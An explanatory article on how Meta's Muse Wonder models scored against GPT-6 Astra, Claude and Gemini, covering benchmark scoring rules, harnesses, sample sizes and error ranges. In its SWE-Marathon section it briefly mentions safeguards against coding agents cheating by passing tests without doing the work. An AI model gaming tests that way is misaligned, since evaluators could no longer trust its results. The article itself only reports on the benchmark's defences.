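# How Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Scored Against GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini

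## The models compared and how agent benchmarks are scored

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are large language models that Meta released on 12 October 2026. Meta built them to work as agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. An agent might change a program, run it, read the error and try again, for minutes or hours. With the release, Meta published a table of 14 results that compares the two models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. How the Meta models rank against GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini depends a good deal on those rules and on which of the two Meta models produced the score.

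### The two Meta models

Muse Wonder is the standard model, and Muse Wonder Full, or Full for short, is the stronger one. According to Meta's launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), the standard model went on sale that day through Muse Code and the Meta Model API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Full went only to Muse Code subscribers. Muse Code is Meta's coding agent, a program that runs in a terminal, writes code and checks the results. It can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, as Engadget's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* describes.

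Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full followed a quick series of Muse Spark releases. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a launch write-up on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, dates the first Spark to April, version 1.2 to August, alongside Muse Code, and version 1.3 to September. Meta says the Wonder models start from larger and stronger base models than Spark did. It has not released the weights of either Wonder model, so nobody outside the company can run them on their own machines.

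Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Muse Spark 1.3 costs $1.25 and $4.25, so Muse Wonder is roughly three to five times as expensive. The Rundown's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026) gives the example of a request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, which costs 18 cents with Muse Wonder and under 5 cents with Spark.

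A third rate, the one for cached input, matters as much for agents. An agent typically sends the model the whole record of the job at every step, and most of that text is the same as in the previous step. Meta charges $0.20 per million tokens for this repeated input. Fifty steps that each resend 100,000 tokens of history would cost $1 at the cached rate, compared with $20 at the ordinary input rate.

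Muse Wonder Full has no public price per token and is available through two Muse Code plans, Power Usage at $50 a month and Maximum Usage at $200. By default, Meta may train future models on subscribers' code and conversations, but users can turn this off. This default does not apply to pay-as-you-go use of Muse Wonder through the API. The consumer app, Muse, is a separate product with its own subscription, and at launch Meta said only that Muse Wonder would be added to it soon.

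The two models look alike in most other respects. PyTorchKR lists the same inputs for both (text, images, video, audio and PDF files) and the same context window of about a million tokens. The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once. MapleHill Labs' *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) reports that a single answer from Muse Wonder can use most of that window, up to 943,718 tokens.

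Both models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model computes before it answers and runs from "minimal" to "max". PyTorchKR reports that Meta's developer documentation explicitly states that setting Muse Wonder to maximum effort does not select Full. Testers therefore cannot use the API to reproduce the scores Meta lists for Full at maximum effort. Without special access from Meta, an outside tester has to buy one of the two plans and work inside Muse Code.

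### The rivals in October 2026

Meta's table has three competitors in it. Two further models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, come into the comparison through outside evaluators.

- **GPT-6 Astra** was OpenAI's new model. On 1 September the company said it would release Astra soon and would keep the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a smaller group of testers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).
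- **Claude Opus 5.5** was Anthropic's leading model at the time, three weeks old when Meta launched. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) places it level with Claude Fable 5.1 on most work.
- **Claude Fable 5.1** was Anthropic's previous flagship, only a few weeks older than Opus 5.5 and a good deal more expensive to use.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5** was another member of the Claude 5.5 family. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports it level with Full on an outside index that averages several benchmarks.
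- **Gemini 4 Argon** was Google's entry, from a generation of models that Axios described as still in training on 2 September.

Muse Wonder has the same token prices as its closest rival, Opus 5.5. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. Any difference in cost between the two therefore depends on how many tokens each model uses to finish a task. Muse Wonder Full is sold through a monthly plan, so it has no fixed cost per task to compare.

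### From a task to a score

An agent benchmark gives a model a task and an environment to do it in. For coding, that might be a copy of a real software project, a written request to add a feature, and a limit on time or tokens. A language model only takes in text or other input, such as images, and produces text, so it needs a second piece of software, the harness, to act on the project. The harness passes the request to the model, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the output back, trims the session record when it grows too long, and handles crashes. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the limit is reached.

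The benchmark then grades the result. If a computer can check it, automatic tests determine whether the program behaves as requested. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, though a badly written one can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. For work such as a legal memo or health advice, benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a person or, more often, another language model grades the answer.

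Finally, the evaluator averages the scores across all tasks. A model's output can vary from run to run, so a careful evaluator runs each task several times and averages those results too. Counting only the best of four attempts at each task would produce higher scores, but they would measure the model's best attempt rather than its average performance.

The final score therefore depends on the harness and effort setting as well as the model. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, it wrote that it had "co-trained" the model with Muse Code (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). A model trained in one harness will probably do better there than in an unfamiliar one, so testing every model in a common harness may penalise those that trained with their own. Letting each developer use its own harness comes closer to what customers get, but then part of any gap in scores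 comes from the software around the model. The Rundown notes that some comparisons in Meta's scorecard use different agent systems.

Scores also depend on the effort setting. Meta's launch post plots scores for Muse Spark 1.3 and Full at several effort settings, and both models score higher when they compute more. Comparing one model at "max" with another at a middle setting is therefore partly a comparison of computing budgets.

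### Partial credit and all-pass

Benchmarks can score an agent's work against a rubric in two ways. For example, an agent might have to read a lease and a tenant's emails and write a memo on whether the tenant can leave early. The rubric has ten criteria, such as naming the right break clause, giving the correct notice date and mentioning the unpaid deposit. A memo that meets nine of the ten scores 90% under average rubric credit but zero under all-pass scoring, which credits a task only if every criterion is met.

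Now let two invented models write the memo four times each.

| | Criteria met in each run | Average rubric credit | All-pass score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 10, 10, 6, 6 | 80% | 50% |

Model A wins by ten points under one rule and loses by fifty under the other, on the same memos. The better rule depends on how the memos will be used. Model A saves more work if a lawyer is going to check and finish the draft anyway, but it is useless if the memo goes straight to the client and the one thing it always gets wrong is the notice date.

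All-pass scores also change more than rubric scores as a model improves. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it would meet all ten about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). At 95% per criterion, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time, so a five-point gain in rubric credit becomes a 25-point gain in the all-pass score. Real failures tend to cluster (a model that misreads the lease will miss several criteria at once), so actual all-pass scores are usually higher than this calculation predicts, but they still exaggerate modest differences.

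Developers' published figures also show that the ranking of two models can depend on the scoring method. The product page for Meta's earlier *Muse Spark* models gives both partial-credit and binary (all-or-nothing) scores for one benchmark. One model scores 66.9 with partial credit and 32.0 with binary scoring, while another scores 68.3 and 31.4, so the second model is ahead on the first measure and behind on the other. The gaps are only 1.4 and 0.6 points, which raises the question of how large a gap must be to be meaningful.

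### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For a pass rate *p* (written as a fraction) on *n* independent tasks, with one run each, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of a pass rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, that is 0.05, or five percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so this model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Rubric credit varies less from task to task, so for an average rubric score the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

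It also accounts only for chance. If the grading model is too lenient with a certain style of writing, or the harness suits one competitor better than the others, adding tasks will not correct the bias.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the error in a benchmark score. They average out the variation within a task, where the same model may pass on one run and fail on the next, but not the uncertainty from which tasks were included in the set. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half and a 10% chance of passing each task in the other. One run per task gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 4.2, and further runs cannot bring it below 4.0. Treating the 500 runs as 500 separate tasks would give 2.2 points, which greatly understates the error.

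Testing both models on the same tasks often gives a much more precise estimate of the gap between their scores. If they are tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so it is larger than either error alone. On a shared set, both models tend to find the same tasks hard or easy, so most of that variation cancels out and the remaining variation comes from tasks where their results differ.

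Suppose model A passes 55 of 100 tasks and model B passes 50. If the results are treated as separate samples, the five-point gap has a standard error of 7.1 points. A better method is to compare the results task by task. If both models passed the same 45 tasks, only A passed another ten, and only B passed another five, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.8 points. The gap is still less than twice that, so A's lead remains unproven. This better method requires both models' results on every task. A reader who has only a table of averages can calculate only the first standard error, and only if the developer reports the number of tasks.

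## Meta's launch table and where its numbers came from

Meta's table compares five models: Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. It has no Gemini column. PyTorchKR divides the 14 rows into nine on personal and professional agents, four on coding and one for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index averages scores from several benchmarks that an outside company runs.

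### The scores

Most of the scores below appear in Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch. The MemoryBench row comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), a post on an automated site that audits AI news. A dash marks a missing score.

| Result | Muse Wonder | Full | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
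| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | – | 13.1 | 4.2 | – | 8.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | – | 45.4 | 41.2 | – | 41.6 |
| MemoryBench (memory across conversations) | 85.6 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| Six other agent results | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 78.8 | 79.0 | just over 74 | – | just over 74 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long coding jobs) | – | 57.5 | 46.3 | – | 42.5 |
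| Two other coding results | – | – | – | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 52 | 56 | 58 | – | 53 |

The legal and office scores are probably Full's, because Huxiu gives them straight after Full's SWE-Marathon result and credits them to "it", but the wording is ambiguous. Huxiu lists DeepSWE scores of 79.0 and 78.8 for the two models, and Leiphone's *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车* (2026), another Chinese article, assigns the 79.0 to Full.

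Press coverage often confuses the two models. Huxiu's summary, for example, credits Muse Wonder with beating Opus 5.5 and Astra on SWE-Marathon, although Muse Wonder Full earned the score of 57.5. A developer who bought API access after reading that summary would not get the model that achieved that score.

### Wins and losses

PyTorchKR counted seven rows in which one of the two Muse models comes first and six in which Opus 5.5 does. That leaves one row for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The Stochastic Parrot compared each Muse model with Opus 5.5 alone and found that Muse Wonder Full wins eight rows and loses six, while Muse Wonder wins five and loses nine.

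The two sets of counts agree. Full loses to Opus 5.5 only in the six rows that Opus leads, so it beats Opus 5.5 in every other row, including the one where Fable or Astra comes first.

Meta leads seven rows of the table, but PyTorchKR found that the standard Muse Wonder beats all three rivals in only four of them. In the other three, it trails at least one rival, and only Muse Wonder Full puts Meta first.

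The scores that reached the press also make Full look much stronger against Opus 5.5 than Meta's whole table does. Full beats Opus 5.5 in five of the six rows with scores above, losing only on the index. Across all 14 rows, it has eight wins and six losses, so it must have won three and lost five of the other eight.

An 8–6 record is very weak evidence that one model is better. If two models were equally good and each of the 14 results were an independent coin toss, there would be a 79% chance that one of them won at least eight. Muse Wonder's 5–9 record against Opus 5.5 isn't strong evidence either, since a split at least that uneven would occur 42% of the time.

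Full does better against GPT-6 Astra, beating it in 11 of the 14 rows, including all six whose scores are given above. If each row were a coin toss, a split of 11–3 or wider would occur about 6% of the time. The real odds are harder to state because Meta chose the rows and they aren't independent. A model that does well on one long coding test will probably do well on another.

Counting rows also ignores the margins. Full's 11.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 on SWE-Marathon counts only as much as its two-point deficit on the index. Adding up the margins wouldn't fix this, because a point on the index isn't equivalent to a point on a legal benchmark where the best score shown is 13.1.

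### How far "state-of-the-art" holds

In its launch post, Meta writes that the Muse Wonder series "achieves state-of-the-art results across key benchmarks" for agents, memory and coding. This is true if it means that one of the two models has the best score in the table on some important tests. One or the other leads in half the rows, and by wide margins on MemoryBench and SWE-Marathon.

The post's subtitle goes further and describes "a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents". Together, the two Muse models lead between three and five of the nine agent rows, a bare majority at best. They lead seven rows in total, all for agents or coding, since Opus 5.5 leads the index. At least two of the seven, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, are coding rows, and coding has only four rows. Muse Wonder alone leads four rows in the whole table, so it cannot lead most of the agent rows.

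"State of the art" also depends on which tests a company includes. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Meta's table has no mathematics section. That is reasonable for models Meta built as agents, but it means Full's 11 wins over Astra come from the kind of work Meta was aiming at.

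### The missing Gemini column

Meta used to include Google's models in its comparisons. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro among the rivals to the first Muse Spark, alongside GPT, Claude and Grok models. For Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Meta compared its model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to IntuitionLabs. The October table therefore keeps to the narrower field Meta was already using.

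Part of the reason may be that Gemini 4 was still in training in early September, according to Axios, so Meta may have had no finished version to test. But older Gemini models were available, and The Stochastic Parrot included Gemini 3.8 Flash in its own small test within a day of the launch.

Two outside leaderboards give some idea of what a Gemini column might have looked like, and they point in different directions. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard* ranks models on real prompts and PDF files from professional work, and it includes all five of the models in Meta's table:

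| Model | Score on GDP.pdf |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 33.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |

Gemini trails both Muse models here, so including it would not have made Meta's results look worse. On a legal benchmark that Vals AI runs, however, Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 27.08%, followed by Muse Wonder with 23.75% and Full just behind. Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test in Meta's table, because it runs the tasks differently. But both tests are based on the same benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, so a Gemini column could well have eliminated Full's lead in legal work, which is among its largest in Meta's table in relative terms.

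### Who produced the numbers

A score in a developer's table can come from an outside evaluator that tested all the models, a rival's published results for its own model, or the developer's own test of the rival's model.

The index belongs to the first group, and Harvey LAB-AA and AutomationBench-AA apparently do too. Vals AI describes Harvey LAB-AA as Artificial Analysis's independent version of Harvey's benchmark, with "AA" standing for the company's name. The shared suffix suggests that AutomationBench-AA has the same origin. Meta chose to print these three rows, but if it copied the scores from Artificial Analysis, it played no part in running the models. Full beats Opus 5.5 on the two "AA" tests and trails it on the index, so its advantage on some professional tasks doesn't rest only on Meta's own testing.

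Meta built MemoryBench and keeps it internal, so Meta produced every score in that row, including its competitors' scores.

Meta reports a score of 57.5 for Full on SWE-Marathon, a public benchmark, but PyTorchKR notes that the official leaderboard has Full at 53.1%. According to Leiphone's description of Meta's model card, GPT-6 Astra ran on this benchmark in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

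The source of the DeepSWE scores is less clear, since Huxiu and Leiphone print them without saying who ran the models. In its methodology for the first Muse Spark, Meta prioritized rivals' self-reported results for coding and agent benchmarks. If it did the same in October, the rivals' DeepSWE scores may come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Self-reported scores are biased because each company chooses settings that suit its model. They can also follow different scoring rules. Vellum, a software company, reports from the Astra launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on the health benchmark HealthBench Professional and Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%, both adjusted for answer length. A table that listed those figures beside unadjusted scores would be comparing two different measures.

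### What "best-effort" runs of rivals mean

In the model card, Meta describes its runs of rival models as best-effort and concedes that it may not have tuned them optimally. A badly chosen harness setting, such as too short a time limit on commands, is much more likely to make a capable model fail a task than to make a weak one pass.

The scores Meta measured for rivals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the gaps in those rows are more likely to be too wide than too narrow. Meta's engineers know how their own model behaves and can keep fixing the set-up until it works well. They have less experience with a competitor's model and less reason to keep fixing its set-up.

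The exact amount is unknown, but the two SWE-Marathon scores for Full give a sense of how much too wide the gaps could be. Full's score is 4.4 points higher in Meta's table than on the official leaderboard. Some of that difference may be due to chance or a different effort setting. Even so, it is larger than Full's 3.8-point lead over Astra on AutomationBench-AA, and slightly larger than Muse Wonder's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 on MemoryBench.

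Meta has a fair case for running its rivals' models itself and admitting the limits. Rivals often haven't published a score on a given test, and they can't have one on Meta's internal tests, so Meta would otherwise have to leave the cell empty or drop the test. No company can tune Claude as well as Anthropic can, and a reader who knows this can treat any lead for Meta's model as an upper estimate. Meta also helped offset the bias by running Astra in Codex and Fable in Claude Code, the software their own developers built for them.

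Meta's earlier methodology had a stronger safeguard against bad runs. For the first Muse Spark, Meta generally used the higher of the rival's self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction of it, so a bad run by Meta could not lower a rival's score below the published one. This rule slightly favours rivals. If two independent measurements each have a standard error of three points, the higher one overstates the true score by about 1.7 points on average.

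That safeguard cannot help with an internal benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic have no MemoryBench scores of their own to compare with Meta's, so the score from a badly tuned run would appear in the table uncorrected. The model card's general caveat doesn't let readers adjust for this, because it doesn't estimate how much poor tuning may have lowered each rival's score.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat Full's scores through the API

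The Meta Model API serves only the standard model, whatever the effort setting, so nobody can use it to reproduce the "Muse Wonder Full (max)" column. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, doesn't solve this because PyTorchKR lists Muse Wonder there but not Full.

Muse Code subscribers can run Full, but they cannot run the most informative experiment, which would test Full, Opus 5.5 and Astra in the same neutral harness to see how much of the gap remained. Subscribers trying to reproduce Full's 57.5 on SWE-Marathon could also choose the wrong effort setting. The column heading says "max", but Leiphone reports from the model card that the score came from the "xhigh" setting.

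Outside evaluators, including Surge AI and Vals AI, have still tested Full and list scores for it. Those scores help check the model's general standing but not the specific numbers in Meta's table. Even the standard model can be hard to test. The Stochastic Parrot tried to call Muse Wonder but couldn't, because the site sends requests only to services that keep no copy of the data.

### Sample sizes and error ranges

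Meta published much more about its testing in July. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* has more than 110 pages, most of them on safety. About 11 pages cover general capabilities, with notes on individual benchmarks. One appendix is about configurations and scaffolds (another word for harnesses), and another is about sample sizes and confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true scores.

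The model card for the Wonder models covers everything, including safety, in 13 pages. The Stochastic Parrot found that the card's paragraph on MemoryBench doesn't give the number of items in the test. Without that number, readers can't calculate even the simplest error range for the MemoryBench row.

If each item is pass-or-fail, each model has one run, and a reader has only the averages, the test would need about 650 items for Muse Wonder's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 to reach two standard errors. With 100 items, the standard error of the gap would be 5.2 points, larger than the gap itself. Meta has the individual results, so it could use fewer items by comparing the models item by item.

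Muse Wonder leads Muse Wonder Full by 0.1 points in that row, which is too small a gap to rank the two models on any realistic sample. On the same assumptions, it would take about a million items to show that the difference was real.

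## Coding: DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Marathon

Meta's two best-known coding results come from DeepSWE 1.1 and SWE-Marathon, both public benchmarks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, while SWE-Marathon has only 20. Because these counts are published, readers can calculate how much of each lead could be chance, which they can't do for MemoryBench.

### What a DeepSWE task involves

DeepSWE comes from the startup Datacurve. The dataset's download page, *DeepSWE*, lists tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each task contains a written instruction, a specific version of a real open-source project, and a file for rebuilding the software environment the project needs. The agent must change the code to do what the instruction describes.

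People wrote DeepSWE's tasks and tests, and they kept the instructions short. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS programs can take a slice of a list by giving its start and end. The agent has to add a third number, the step, so that a program can take every second item, for instance, and the change has to work for strings of text as well. Solutions in DeepSWE need around 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark.

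DeepSWE uses all-pass scoring. According to the developer site Tenten, a task passes only if the agent's code passes two sets of handwritten tests, one for the new feature and one for existing behavior. An agent that adds the step to lists but forgets strings would get no credit. Such omissions are common enough that Datacurve's James Shi made them a theme of a talk on the benchmark (Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*).

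The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, explains that the tests check what the program does and don't require a particular implementation. Datacurve never submitted its solutions to the projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Agents work without internet access. On the public leaderboard, every model uses the same small open-source harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts all 113 tasks four times. The score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but a crash on the model provider's side is excluded.

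Datacurve released version 1.1 in June 2026 with the same tasks and a new grading procedure. The grader now takes the code the agent committed, or formally saved to the project, and tests it in a clean environment. Other changes to the agent's workspace, such as installed packages or edited settings files, no longer affect the result. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve also removed some flaky tests, which can pass or fail at random on identical code, and repaired tasks that had broken because outside software had changed. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those in version 1.0. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 70% to 67%.

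### The scores, including Gemini's

*DeepSWE 1.1*, from the tracking site LLM Reference, records who ran each model. Its figures appear below, with an approximate score for Claude Opus 5.5 from press coverage of Meta's table.

| Model and effort setting | DeepSWE 1.1 | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder Full, max | 79.0% | Meta |
| Muse Wonder, max | 78.8% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon, highest level | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
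| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 74.1% | Datacurve |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | just over 74% | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 73.8% | Datacurve |

Gemini 4 Argon scored much closer to the Muse models than any rival in Meta's table. Google used mini-SWE-agent for its run, and LLM Reference recorded the score on 17 October, five days after Meta's launch. Including Argon cuts Full's lead over the best rival from about five points to 1.1, a little more than one task. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Datacurve's leaderboard when Tenten checked it on 4 September.

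The row in Meta's table probably combines Meta's own test results with scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. Tenten reports that Meta did this for Muse Spark 1.3 in September, running its own model at maximum effort in mini-SWE-agent and taking the other scores from the leaderboard. Astra's 74.1% on that leaderboard matches the figure of just over 74 in Meta's October table, so Astra's score most likely comes from Datacurve rather than OpenAI. That would make it more trustworthy, because Datacurve has no stake in the result. Meta is still the only source for the two Muse scores, and LLM Reference does not record which harness Meta used for them.

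Effort settings affect scores here too. In Anthropic's July tests of one of its models, the score rose from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum. Meta ran both Muse models at "max". Astra's 74.1% is its best published result on Datacurve's leaderboard, so Meta doesn't seem to have picked a weak setting for Astra. It is harder to know whether "max" and "xhigh" use similar amounts of computing, since every company defines its own settings.

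DeepSWE used to separate the leading models better than it does now. When it launched, VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led its nearest competitor by 16 points, while the same companies' models had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro. In LLM Reference's list, the top eight entries are within five points.

### What a five-point lead is worth

Full leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.9 points, which is five or six tasks out of 113. With one run per task, the standard error is 3.8 points for Full's score and 4.1 for Astra's. Treating the two as separate samples gives a standard error of 5.6 points for the gap, which is larger than the gap. Full could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points worse than Astra to 16 points better.

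Running each task four times makes the scores more precise, and the 79.0% score suggests that Meta did so. One run of 113 tasks can't produce 79.0%, because 89 passes give 78.8% and 90 give 79.6%. Two or three runs can't produce it either. Four runs make 452 attempts, and 357 passes give 79.0%.

On the same assumption, Muse Wonder's 78.8% is 356 passes, so the two Muse models would differ by one successful attempt out of 452 on DeepSWE. That is no reason to pay for Full over the standard model, which is good news for developers who can get only Muse Wonder through the API.

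Four runs can at most halve the standard error of Muse Wonder Full's lead over GPT-6 Astra, to 2.8 points, and only if all the tasks were equally hard. Even then, the lead would be less than two standard errors.

Datacurve's June leaderboard listed Fable 5 at 70%, plus or minus 4 points, and GPT-5.5 at 67%, plus or minus 6. Epoch AI describes these as run-to-run ranges, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. More runs would narrow the ranges, but Fable 5 at maximum effort cost $21.63 per task, so four runs of the full set would cost almost $9,800.

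A comparison task by task could be more decisive. Suppose Full passes six more tasks than Astra in a single run, a lead of 5.3 points. If Full alone solved seven tasks and Astra alone solved one, the standard error would be 2.5 points, just small enough for the lead to count as evidence. If Full alone solved 16 and Astra alone solved ten, the standard error would be 4.5 points, which is too large. The lead would therefore count as evidence only if the two models failed on almost exactly the same tasks. That's possible, since some tasks may be too hard for any current model, but the averages don't show which tasks each model failed.

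Both Muse models probably belong in the leading group on DeepSWE. If Meta's runs followed the public rules, their scores make it unlikely that either model trails Opus 5.5 or Astra by much. The scores don't establish that either model ranks first, and the evidence is weakest for a lead over Gemini 4 Argon.

### SWE-Marathon: few tasks, very long ones

Most coding benchmarks consist of jobs a programmer might treat as a single ticket. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces a benchmark of work that takes hours and millions of tokens. The benchmark, a project of Abundant AI, has 20 tasks, each with its own working environment, a human-written reference solution, and several layers of checks.

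ZenML's *Project-Scale Autonomous Coding Agent Benchmarking with Multi-Hour Trajectories* (2026) lists four families of tasks: copying software libraries, copying complete web products, machine-learning engineering, and algorithms. An agent may have to build an application from nothing, rewrite an entire codebase or write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. Hidden tests check the result, and some checks compare the agent's program with the reference version. A second AI agent tests the web products by using them in a browser. The benchmark also has safeguards against agents cheating, for example by passing the tests without doing the work.

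Desai (2026), an engineer at Abundant AI, said in the talk *SWE-Marathon* that the average attempt at the benchmark used 31 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. Since a context window holds about a million tokens, an agent can't fit the full record of such a job in context and has to work from summaries and saved files. The best agent at the time of the talk completed 26% of attempts, and by October Muse Wonder Full's score was about twice that.

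Meta uses SWE-Marathon as evidence of what it calls Active Focus, the ability to keep working towards a hard goal when the first approach fails. Meta says it trained both Wonder models on a variety of long-running tasks, so a high SWE-Marathon score is evidence that this training worked on the kind of job it was meant for. The score doesn't measure how far the improvement carries over to shorter or less familiar work.

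Full's leads over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Meta's table are the widest among the coding scores that reached the press, but a benchmark with 20 tasks also has very wide error ranges:

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error with one run | Standard error with four runs, if all tasks are equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full and Opus 5.5, Meta's table | 11.2 | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| Full and GPT-6 Astra, Meta's table | 15.0 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
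| Full and Sonnet 5.5, public leaderboard | 1.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 |

Full's 15-point lead over Astra comes closest to two standard errors, but only under the most generous assumption about the tasks. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence. As with DeepSWE, per-task results might show a clearer difference.

Full's 11-point lead gives a buyer with no other information a reason to expect it to do better than Opus 5.5 on very long coding jobs. But it wouldn't be surprising if Opus 5.5 scored higher on another 20 projects of the same kind.

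### Why Full has two scores

PyTorchKR reports that Full leads the public leaderboard with 53.1%, lower than the 57.5% Meta gives, and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 51.3%. PyTorchKR doesn't explain why Full's two scores differ.

All three scores in Meta's table are consistent with four attempts at each of the 20 tasks. Out of 80 attempts, Full would have passed 46 (57.5%), Opus 5.5 37 (46.3%) and Astra 34 (42.5%). Sonnet's public score also fits, with 41 passes. Full's public score doesn't, because 42 passes give 52.5% and 43 give 53.8%. Eight attempts per task would match it, with 85 passes out of 160 (53.1%), although the leaderboard might instead have excluded some failed runs. Either way, the public score probably comes from a different set of runs rather than an adjustment to Meta's result.

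If so, luck could account for the whole difference. With 80 attempts in one set of runs and 160 in the other, on the same tasks, the difference between their scores could have a standard error of up to 6.8 points. The observed difference is less than one task's worth of credit. A change in the effort setting, time limit or harness version might also have lowered the score.

The public leaderboard is the better source for comparing Full with Sonnet 5.5 because it lists both models. A lead of 1.8 points there is about a third of a task, so the two are nearly tied. Meta's table, by contrast, shows Full more than 11 points ahead of the best Claude model in that row.

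It's also a little odd that Sonnet 5.5 scores higher on the leaderboard than Opus 5.5 does in Meta's table, since Opus ranks above Sonnet in Anthropic's range. Sonnet may be better at these tasks. But five points is one task out of 20, and Meta may have got a lower score from Opus than Anthropic would have. Because the two scores come from different sources, we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

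### A test of models or a test of products

Meta's model card warns about the SWE-Marathon row. As Leiphone describes it, the models ran in different harnesses, Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, so the row isn't a controlled comparison.

The harness matters a great deal in a job of 31 million tokens. Leiphone gives the example of an agent whose tests print thousands of lines, which can make the model lose track of the original request unless the harness picks out the important errors. A good harness may also save checkpoints, so the agent can undo an early mistake without starting again.

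Other benchmarks suggest how large the effect is. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of questions about large codebases, two models scored three to five points higher in their own developers' products than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Claude Code and 30 in mini-SWE-agent. But the data company Snorkel AI found almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra on LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design software libraries for other agents to use. Astra scored 45.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 44.1% in Codex.

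Effects this small can't explain a 15-point lead over Astra. However, both of those benchmarks involve much less work than SWE-Marathon, and a harness has more chances to help or harm over a longer job. It is also unclear which models the mismatch favored. Codex and Claude Code probably helped Astra and Fable. Running all the models in one basic harness might have lowered every score, and Full's could have fallen the most if it depends heavily on Muse Code.

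The row is therefore weak evidence for comparing the models themselves. It can't show that Full plans better or makes fewer mistakes than Astra, because better software around the model could have produced the same result. DeepSWE's public leaderboard is much better for comparing models because it uses the same harness for all of them.

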